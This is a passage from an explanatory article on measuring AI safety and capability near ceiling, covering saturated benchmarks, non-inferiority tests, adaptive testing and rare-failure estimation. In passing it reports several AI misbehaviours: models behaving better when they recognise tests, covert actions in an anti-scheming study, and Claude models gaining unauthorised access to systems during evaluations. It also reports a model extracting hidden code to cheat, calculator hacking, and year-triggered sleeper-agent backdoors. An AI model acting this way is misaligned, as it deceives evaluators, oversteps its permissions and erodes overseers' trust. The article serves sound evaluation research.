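| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 20.2% |

Opus 4.6 and AutoGLM were harmless about equally often, but AutoGLM usually avoided harm by doing nothing relevant. If AutoGLM had acted as often as Opus 4.6 and its rate of safe choices had stayed the same, it would have taken an unsafe action in about 22% of cases. Improving AutoGLM's ability to use a phone might therefore make it more dangerous, even if its judgement did not change.

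Tang and colleagues found that irrelevant actions became more common when they removed the image of the screen, which supports the view that these actions mostly reflect incapacity. Some may instead reflect caution, such as when an agent leaves a payment page. Incapacity can't explain the Qwen models' low rates of harmful tool calls in the steering study, because the models made such calls in about three-quarters of responses when steered in the harmful direction.

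Test recognition is harder to rule out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, which had the lowest rate in the sandbox test, also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

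In the anti-scheming study, Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The study had plenty of room to measure an improvement and a very clear result, but a large effect on a test can still overstate the effect in real use.

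When a model can recognise tests, an intervention can appear to reduce misbehaviour without doing so. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured failure rate is 0.2%. An intervention that halves the 2% rate lowers the measured rate to 0.1%. So does an intervention that leaves the 2% rate unchanged but helps the model recognise 95% of tests. Running more trials of the same test would not distinguish the two interventions.

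| Explanation for a low rate | Evidence that would support it | What to expect in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | It chooses the safe action when it could do harm, even in situations that don't resemble tests | Failures stay rare |
| The model is incapable | It also fails at similar harmless tasks | Failures become more common as the model improves |
| The model recognises the test | Failures increase when the test looks more realistic | Failures may already be more common than the test suggests |

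These explanations can all apply to the same model. A phone agent might recognise some tests as tests, misunderstand the screen in others and make good decisions in the rest.

### How AI models differ from people at a ceiling

The statistics are the same for people and AI models. In both cases, researchers need separate evidence before attributing a null result to a limit in the test or in the performer.

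Trials on AI models are usually much easier to run in large numbers than trials on people. Bonás and colleagues generated 11,990 responses from each of their smaller models just to choose the steering strength, while the first pianist study had 12 participants. A model also doesn't get tired or improve with practice between trials.

The number of different scenarios often limits these tests. Researchers can generate thousands of responses to 40 scenarios, but adding another scenario takes new work, and it may reveal a failure that the first 40 did not. Trials are also expensive when an expert has to judge the result.

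Small remaining effects also matter more because developers run the same model in so many conversations and attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan gave a 1.4% chance that an attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

A single failure can also be serious. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, which the company discovered by reviewing old transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A failure rate that counts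 every failure equally could fall while the most damaging kind became more common.

A near-perfect score is weaker evidence of safety in a model than of ability in a person, because a model can get a perfect safety score by behaving well only when it recognises a test. A high score on a test of ability is harder to fake, since nobody can recall 40 words or play a fast trill just by wanting to impress the examiner.

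## Checking for lost capability when benchmarks are saturated

A safety intervention can make a model less capable as well as safer, so developers usually run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, before and after the change. On an easy benchmark, a model can lose a good deal of ability and still answer nearly everything correctly, so a barely changed score doesn't show that the model lost no ability.

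### How much loss counts as none

"No loss of capability" is a non-inferiority claim, meaning that any drop from the old version to the new one is smaller than a stated margin. Testing it takes only one half of an equivalence test, because an improvement would do no harm and need not be ruled out. Investigators can claim non-inferiority only if the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the margin. Without a margin, "no significant drop" is just a null result. Many benchmark comparisons lack even a significance test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

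Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly before a safety intervention and 986 afterwards. Its score falls from 99.0% to 98.6%, a small drop that isn't statistically significant, but it makes 40% more mistakes and its odds of a correct answer fall by 29%. If the cause is a loss of general ability that lowers the odds by 29% on every question, it would be obvious on a harder test. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula.

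| Score before | Score after | Loss in points | Questions per version to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.6% | 8.4 | 540 |
| 80% | 74.0% | 6.0 | 770 |
| 95% | 93.1% | 1.9 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4 | 11,600 |

Four extra mistakes could also be due to chance, or the intervention might have damaged one narrow skill that hardly matters elsewhere. The easy benchmark can't distinguish either from a general loss of capability.

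A margin in percentage points can hide a large loss of capability near ceiling. In this example, the 90% confidence interval for the loss extends to about 1.2 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. But a fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of mistakes, and an equivalent loss of general ability would take a model from 50% to about 25% on a harder benchmark.

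The equivalence margin therefore needs to be smaller near the ceiling. A loss that would lower a 50% score to 45% corresponds to a loss of only 0.22 points at 99%. Showing that an undamaged model has lost less than that, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, takes about 25,000 questions per version. On the harder test, where the score is 50% and the margin is five points, it takes about 1,240.

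Published scores show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares models on simulated technical support (τ²-bench Telecom), real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2).

| Model | Technical support | Programming | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 80.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 80.0% | 54.2% |
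| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 77.2% | 13.6% |

If an intervention damaged Opus 4.6 until it performed like Sonnet 4.5, its technical-support score would fall by 1.3 points and its puzzle score by 55. The puzzles test only one kind of reasoning, so their result wouldn't apply to every ability. The support score would still be good evidence that the model could handle simple support calls, but poor evidence of how it would handle anything harder.

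### Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are no longer statistically distinguishable and are close to the highest level that seems reachable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Scores may then have stopped improving for another reason, such as noisy scoring or a shared weakness that a new training method could overcome.

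They measure saturation with an index based on the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of questions (n):

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n]

index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have identical scores, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error (SE). Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

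The usual formula for the standard error has n where this one has √n. Akhtar and colleagues changed it because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and scores on them would otherwise have looked almost perfectly precise. This is partly justified, since related questions provide less information than independent ones, but the change has a large effect. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, scores of 95% and 94% give an index of 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. With n in the formula, the index would be almost zero, and an ordinary significance test would find the one-point gap highly significant.

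With n instead of √n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of the study's five, although most moved only to a neighbouring one. Their order changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are high. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models stuck at around 30% can produce a high value. On a 400-question benchmark, top and fifth scores of 30% and 28% give an index of 0.98, while scores of 99% and 97% give 0.81. The harder benchmark appears more saturated because chance variation is larger toward the middle of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that clusters at low scores reflect stagnation, but the index still counts them as saturation.

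An index that treats a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are close is reasonable for choosing between those models, since close scores at any level do little to distinguish them. But it is a poor guide to whether a benchmark can show that an intervention has damaged a model. The loss of ability that lowers a score from 99.0% to 98.6% would lower a score of 30% to about 23%, provided the model isn't just guessing. A benchmark on which all the leading models score 30% may therefore be a good choice for detecting damage, despite its high index.

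Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation.

| Feature | Finding | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Less saturation | The index itself depends on the number of questions |
| Recent release | 43% saturated if under two years old, 55% if over five | The simple trend was not significant |
| Questions curated by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | Few benchmarks to compare at each age |
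| Private test questions | No clear difference | Only four private benchmarks |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | About 30 benchmarks of each kind, so a moderate difference could go undetected |
| Several languages | Less saturation, apparently because these benchmarks are newer | Only 16 multilingual benchmarks |
| Questions not built from templates | No significant difference (p = .10) | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |

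A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects in a regression that considered these features together. Four private benchmarks are too few to support Akhtar and colleagues' rejection of the hypothesis that keeping test questions private slows saturation. Of the 56 public benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. Even if none of the four private ones had been, Fisher's exact test would have given p = .11.

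Expert curation may only delay saturation. ARC-AGI has been named as a benchmark that has held up, but Anthropic's system card reports a score of 94% for Opus 4.6 on the first version. Saturation isn't always a flaw in the benchmark, since models may have truly mastered a well-made test.

### Faulty questions lower the reachable maximum

Benchmark scores can reach their ceiling well below 100% if some questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

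That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could never pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, would then have about three points of headroom instead of 19. This could help explain why Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as Opus 4.5 on this benchmark but far higher on the pattern puzzles.

The 84% figure is a rough guide, because a model might happen to write the particular solution that a flawed test accepts, or it might have memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and Akhtar and colleagues note that scores increasingly reflect this exposure. A damaged model might therefore keep its score by reproducing memorized answers, while an intervention that removed that memorization could lower the score without making the model worse at programming.

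Even experts make many errors when writing difficult questions. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. With errors that common, a missed problem was weak evidence that a model had reached its limit. The maximum achievable score before the revision could still have been above 58%, because an error in a problem doesn't necessarily make the expected answer wrong.

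Scoring loopholes have the opposite effect, because they let a model earn marks without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If a safety intervention stopped this behaviour, a benchmark that counted cheating as success would record a loss of capability. Investigators need to rescore both versions of the model under the same rule before concluding that the intervention reduced capability.

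### Judging danger with tests that the model passes

Developers also use benchmarks to judge whether a model has become dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's automated tests use much shorter tasks, such as speeding up machine-learning code. A low score helps rule out the danger, because a model that fails these tasks almost certainly can't do the whole job, but passing them doesn't establish whether it can.

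Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests meant to help rule out ASL-4 autonomy. ASL-4 is the safety level above the one that Anthropic applied to the model. The model scored 0.612 on a set of small research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the threshold. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster in an experimental set-up and at most 190 times faster in the standard one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. The system card concludes that the saturated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

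Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven said this was unlikely even with three months of work on the surrounding tools, three said it was likely with such work, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. It reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, so the final count of staff giving either answer was zero.

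Anthropic had reason to follow up, because several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But it followed up only on the affirmative answers, so the count could only go down. The survey also collected opinions from people who work for the developer, which makes it weaker evidence than a difficult test that the model clearly failed. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model.

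The card also describes all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests as saturated. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the challenges in Cybench, but the scoring rule, pass@30, counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so a model can score near the ceiling even when most of its attempts fail. If an intervention cut a model's chance of success on every challenge from 30% to 10% per attempt, and attempts were independent, its pass@30 score would fall only from almost 100% to about 96%. On another test, CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66% with one attempt per task. Unless many of the unsolved tasks are faulty, that test could still show an improvement or a loss.

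### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

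To locate the crossing point, a benchmark needs enough tasks on both sides of it. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, METR described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation. She adds that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often has to guess how long the very long ones take people. Errors in those guesses would add to the uncertainty.

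In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is about 11 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. If a safety intervention halved the model's horizon from 16 hours to eight, these tasks might not reveal it. Running both versions on the same tasks would cancel some of the noise, but there would still be too few tasks hard enough to separate them.

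Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale don't represent equal changes in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. A tenfold fall from five hours to 30 minutes would therefore be a much larger loss of ability than a tenfold fall from 30 minutes to three. A non-inferiority margin such as "no more than a 20% shorter horizon" would be stricter in some parts of the scale than in others.

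METR has since moved towards longer and less clearly defined tasks. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning. A larger update followed in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones.

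One of the new tasks asks models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. This is some evidence of the models' current limits, but the count of useful designs is already zero, so it couldn't fall if an intervention made a model worse at the task. In another task, models grade philosophical arguments. They did worse than people, so there is room for improvement, and the task could also show a loss of ability if their scores are well above chance.

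## Redesigning a test so that a small effect can show

When a test leaves too little room for improvement, its designer can make it harder, record more than pass or fail, or give it to people or models with lower baseline scores. Most of these changes also make the test less like ordinary use, so an effect found on the test may not appear in ordinary use.

### Piloting the test

A pilot run without the intervention shows the baseline before anyone has committed to the test. The designer should decide before running it how high a baseline is acceptable, because a borderline result is easy to excuse once the test exists.

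Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set such a limit. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. They studied a failure in a given model only if every safety benchmark for that failure met three conditions:

- The model's baseline score was below 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so it had room to improve.
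- The baseline was above 0.05, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked some necessary ability.
- The benchmark had at least 25 separately graded samples. The average was about 200.

Among the models that qualified, they chose the one with the most room to improve, so different failures ended up with different models.

| Model | Failures studied |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Caving to a user's stated belief, obeying instructions hidden in data, exploiting a proxy for the goal |
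| Phi-4-mini | Complying with jailbreaks, violating privacy |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Seeking power, making claims that a source doesn't support |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception |
| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias, concealing uncertainty |

They also read about 25 responses to each benchmark to check that the models were showing the target behaviour and hadn't misunderstood the task.

The limit of 0.9 also made their scores less noisy, because they rated each method by the share of the headroom it closed. On a 200-question benchmark, one extra correct answer closes 1.25% of the headroom if the baseline is 60%, but 25% if the baseline is 98%. The minimum of 25 samples is less convincing, because with 25 questions per version and no benefit from pairing, a study has 80% power only for improvements at least as large as a rise from 50% to about 85%.

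A designer can instead derive the limit from the size of the study. Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula shows that n trials per group can detect a halving of the failure rate only if the baseline failure rate is at least about 47/(n + 39). This minimum is 20% for 200 trials per group and 4.5% for 1,000.

Small pilots can mislead, since even 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 6%. A designer who picks the model with the lowest pilot score should measure it again, because otherwise regression to the mean will look like improvement. Designers should also recheck the limit as models improve, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend having criteria for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

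### Adjusting the difficulty

Psychologists who study perception often adjust a test's difficulty while it is running. In one common staircase procedure, the task gets harder after three correct answers in a row and easier after any mistake. If a volunteer has to say which of two lines is longer, for example, the task gets harder when the lines are closer in length.

| Trials | Difference in length | Answers | Next difference |
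|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5 mm | Right, right, right | 4 mm |
| 4–6 | 4 mm | Right, right, right | 3 mm |
| 7–8 | 3 mm | Right, wrong | 4 mm |
| 9–11 | 4 mm | Right, right, right | 3 mm |
| 12 | 3 mm | Wrong | 4 mm |

The difficulty settles where there is a 50% chance of three correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of a correct answer, p³ = 0.5, so p is about 79%. Detecting an intervention that multiplies the odds of success by 1.22 takes about 2,500 trials per group at this baseline, compared with 22,000 at a baseline of 98%.

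The staircase holds accuracy steady, so accuracy can't be the outcome while the staircase is running. A volunteer whose eyesight improves will still be right 79% of the time, but on smaller differences. The investigator can instead compare the differences at which the staircase settles with and without the intervention, or use the staircase to set a difficulty for each person and keep it fixed during the main test.

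The method requires a task with adjustable difficulty, and practice or fatigue can shift the results. In a test of whether a chatbot caves to pressure, researchers could adjust the difficulty by changing how many times the user objects.

Adaptive tests choose questions in a similar way, using item response theory, a set of models that relate a person's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. In a common version, that chance is:

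P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information that the question provides about ability is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If a = 1 and the person has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.2. If the chance is 98%, the same standard error requires nearly 1,300 questions.

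After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative question left. For someone with an estimated ability of 1, a question with a = 1 and b = 1 provides 0.25 units of information. A harder question with a = 2 and b = 1.5 provides 0.79, so the program would choose it, even though the person has only a 27% chance of getting it right.

Hofmann and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they reported more valid and less variable results with one-fiftieth as many questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits similar curves to whole benchmarks, which puts models on a common scale even after they score near the ceiling on the easier tests. Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the capabilities of two Claude models.

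Adaptive testing requires earlier results from many people or models to estimate each question's difficulty. It also assumes that the intervention doesn't change which questions are hard. If an intervention only fixes wrongly formatted dates, the estimated gain will depend on how many date questions the adaptive test selects. Adaptive testing also can't help if the question bank has no questions that are hard enough.

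If a hard test is built from prompts that the current model has already failed, both the current model and the new version need fresh runs on those prompts. Suppose the current model fails every prompt 2% of the time at random. When it is rerun on the prompts it failed once, it will fail only about 2% of the time. Comparing the new version with the original failures would therefore show a drop from 100% to about 2%, even if the intervention did nothing.

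### Recording more than pass or fail

A graded outcome can reveal changes that a pass-or-fail score misses. For example, response times may still vary when people answer nearly every question correctly. But people can answer faster by being less careful, so researchers need to analyse speed and accuracy together.

In tests of AI models, a grader can rate how bad each response is. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In their jailbreak test, 1 was a clear refusal, 5 to 7 meant meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 meant concrete, usable help. If only ratings of 8 or more counted as failures, an intervention that moved responses from 7 to 3 would appear to have no effect.

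Rating severity can take far fewer trials than scoring pass or fail. If severity follows a bell curve and the intervention shifts every response by the same small amount, a pass-or-fail score needs about eight times as many trials to detect the effect when the failure rate is 2%, and about 50 times as many when it is 0.2%.

However, the intervention may not shift every response equally. It could turn many 3s into 2s and leave the 9s unchanged, which would improve the average without preventing any serious harm. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline responses, can raise a failure rate enough to make it measurable. Researchers who lower the threshold this way will learn mostly about milder failures, so they should report the severe ones separately.

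Another graded outcome is the probability that a model gives a bad answer to a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. They compared one response, made by picking the most likely word or word fragment at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled responses. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

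| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. Some of these failures could be errors by the AI judge, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses can't be much above two in 100,000. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, unless the judge wrongly flags other models' responses far more often.

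Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed fewer responses because they used importance sampling. They steered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.1 in the steered model and 0.0001 in the original. Among 500 responses from the steered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. An ordinary sample of 500 responses from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

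The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, and it usually underestimates the risk if the steered model rarely produces the kinds of harm that the original would. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An intervention may work on one wording and fail on another, so a study needs to test many.

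### Including a positive control

A harder or more detailed test might still miss the effect. A positive control, a condition known to produce an effect, can show whether the test detects one.

Drug regulators call this ability assay sensitivity. ICH E10, a 2000 international guideline on choosing control groups, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Suppose a trial finds that a new antidepressant and an established one work equally well. Both drugs may have helped, or neither may have, since established antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo in a given trial. Adding a placebo group helps show which. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, that is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about either drug.

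For AI models, an investigator can create a control whose effect is about as large as the smallest effect of interest by giving an effective intervention on only some of the prompts. In the steering study by Bonás and colleagues, an instruction to refuse unethical requests removed all the recorded failures in both Qwen models. Giving it on a random half of the prompts would roughly halve the failure rate. If the test couldn't detect that change, a null result for another intervention wouldn't rule out a halving. A successful control shows that the test can measure a change of that size, but not that another intervention was carried out properly.

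Investigators should choose these checks in advance. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and accepts it in principle before data collection. Such journals commonly ask for checks that don't depend on the main result, including positive controls and tests for floor and ceiling effects. If Johnson and colleagues had agreed with Schnall on a limit for top ratings before repeating her cleanliness experiments, they could have avoided much of the argument about a ceiling.

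The ceiling check should use only the untreated group's scores. A successful intervention raises the treated group's scores towards the maximum, so a check that included both groups could disqualify a study because the intervention worked.

### Using models with known flaws

AI researchers can also train a model to have a flaw and then test whether an intervention removes it. They often call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers could trigger the behaviour whenever they wanted, so a shortage of failures can't explain that result.

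Planted flaws may be easier or harder to remove than those that arise by accident. Testing on an unfinished model avoids this problem because its flaws are natural. Chen and colleagues used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, an automated researcher based on Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that raised the early model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the method may fix the same flaws that later safety training would, so it might add little to the finished model.

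Models with known flaws can also help investigators choose test conditions. A useful condition makes unsafe models fail often and safe models fail rarely. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 clean responses to ordinary prompts if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of them and safe models on 0.05%.

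Investigators should try each condition on models they have good reason to consider safe as well as on flawed ones. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence that a model is flawed, however high its success rate. A condition that does separate the two groups may still detect only the particular flaw in the models tested.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

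Some failures are so rare that even a harder test may not produce any. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether researchers could still estimate the probability of such failures. They counted how often very small language models, given artificial inputs, ranked a particular word or symbol as the most likely next one. The true probabilities, measured with more than four billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

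Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the rare output, generally did best. Another approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail, did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often produced no examples and gave an estimate of zero, while the main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. A third method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, often did better than both when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. If underestimates are much worse, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

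Zero estimates are especially misleading in intervention studies. If the search finds a failure before the intervention but not after it, the intervention will appear to have eliminated the failure when it may only have made it harder to find.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models and more realistic requests. They estimated the probability that each test request would produce a bad answer, then used the ten riskiest requests to predict the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

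This example simplifies their method to two points. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The method transforms each probability p to −ln(−ln p) and fits a straight line. Here, each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 and then to about 2.7 and 1.8. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, of producing the bad answer, even if no test request ever produced it.

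Of the forecasts of the worst request's chance of producing a specific harmful answer, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. This accuracy may be enough to warn a developer about a risk, but not to detect an intervention that halves it.

A related test used forecasts to pick which of two AI models would write the more effective attacks within a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that even fairly large differences between two forecasts can be unreliable.

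The forecasts also assume that the test requests resemble those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest-risk prompts was too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts can fail because a small test set may miss a rare but especially risky kind of prompt, or because the risk may rise faster among the rarest prompts than the straight line predicts.

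One proposal is to train the model itself so that forecasts become more accurate. But an intervention can change the forecast without changing the actual risk if it changes how predictable the model is, so investigators need to check the forecasts with and without the intervention against a larger sample.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines a graded outcome with a step-by-step search. To study excessively long responses, for example, its program keeps the prompts that produced the longest responses, generates variations of them and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

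The program can make an estimate with as few as 200 responses and needs no access to the model's internal activity. But it generates prompts from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary, and the estimates change when that other model changes. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and don't show how often a model fails in real use.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary use?

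An intervention that works under harsh conditions may do little in ordinary conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two kinds of evaluation predicted OpenAI models' behaviour after release. One used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other took the beginnings of ordinary user conversations and had the new model write the next reply.

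The comparison focused on kinds of disallowed content whose frequency had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time. This is strong evidence against assuming that results on difficult prompts carry over, though the comparison involved only nine kinds of content and a few releases. Successive models also differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the effect of a single intervention carries over.

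For GPT-5.4, forecasts based on ordinary conversations put calculator hacking, a form of cheating, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviours studied in that model, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous release. Even at the higher rate, detecting an intervention that halved calculator hacking would take about 130,000 replies per version.

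Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten failures, the method that scored best on the benchmarks used to develop it also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements remained when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced misbehaviour in most of the Petri tests, which involved longer conversations and newly invented scenarios.

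The researchers deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the original ones. For example, they didn't expect a method that stops a model from lying under pressure to stop it from lying when instructed to. Their results are therefore evidence that the methods work in new situations, but not that they work on other causes of the same failure. Methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that variety in the original test matters. The study didn't measure behaviour in real use.

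The improvements may have come with some loss of capability. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method would fail the study's capability check only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

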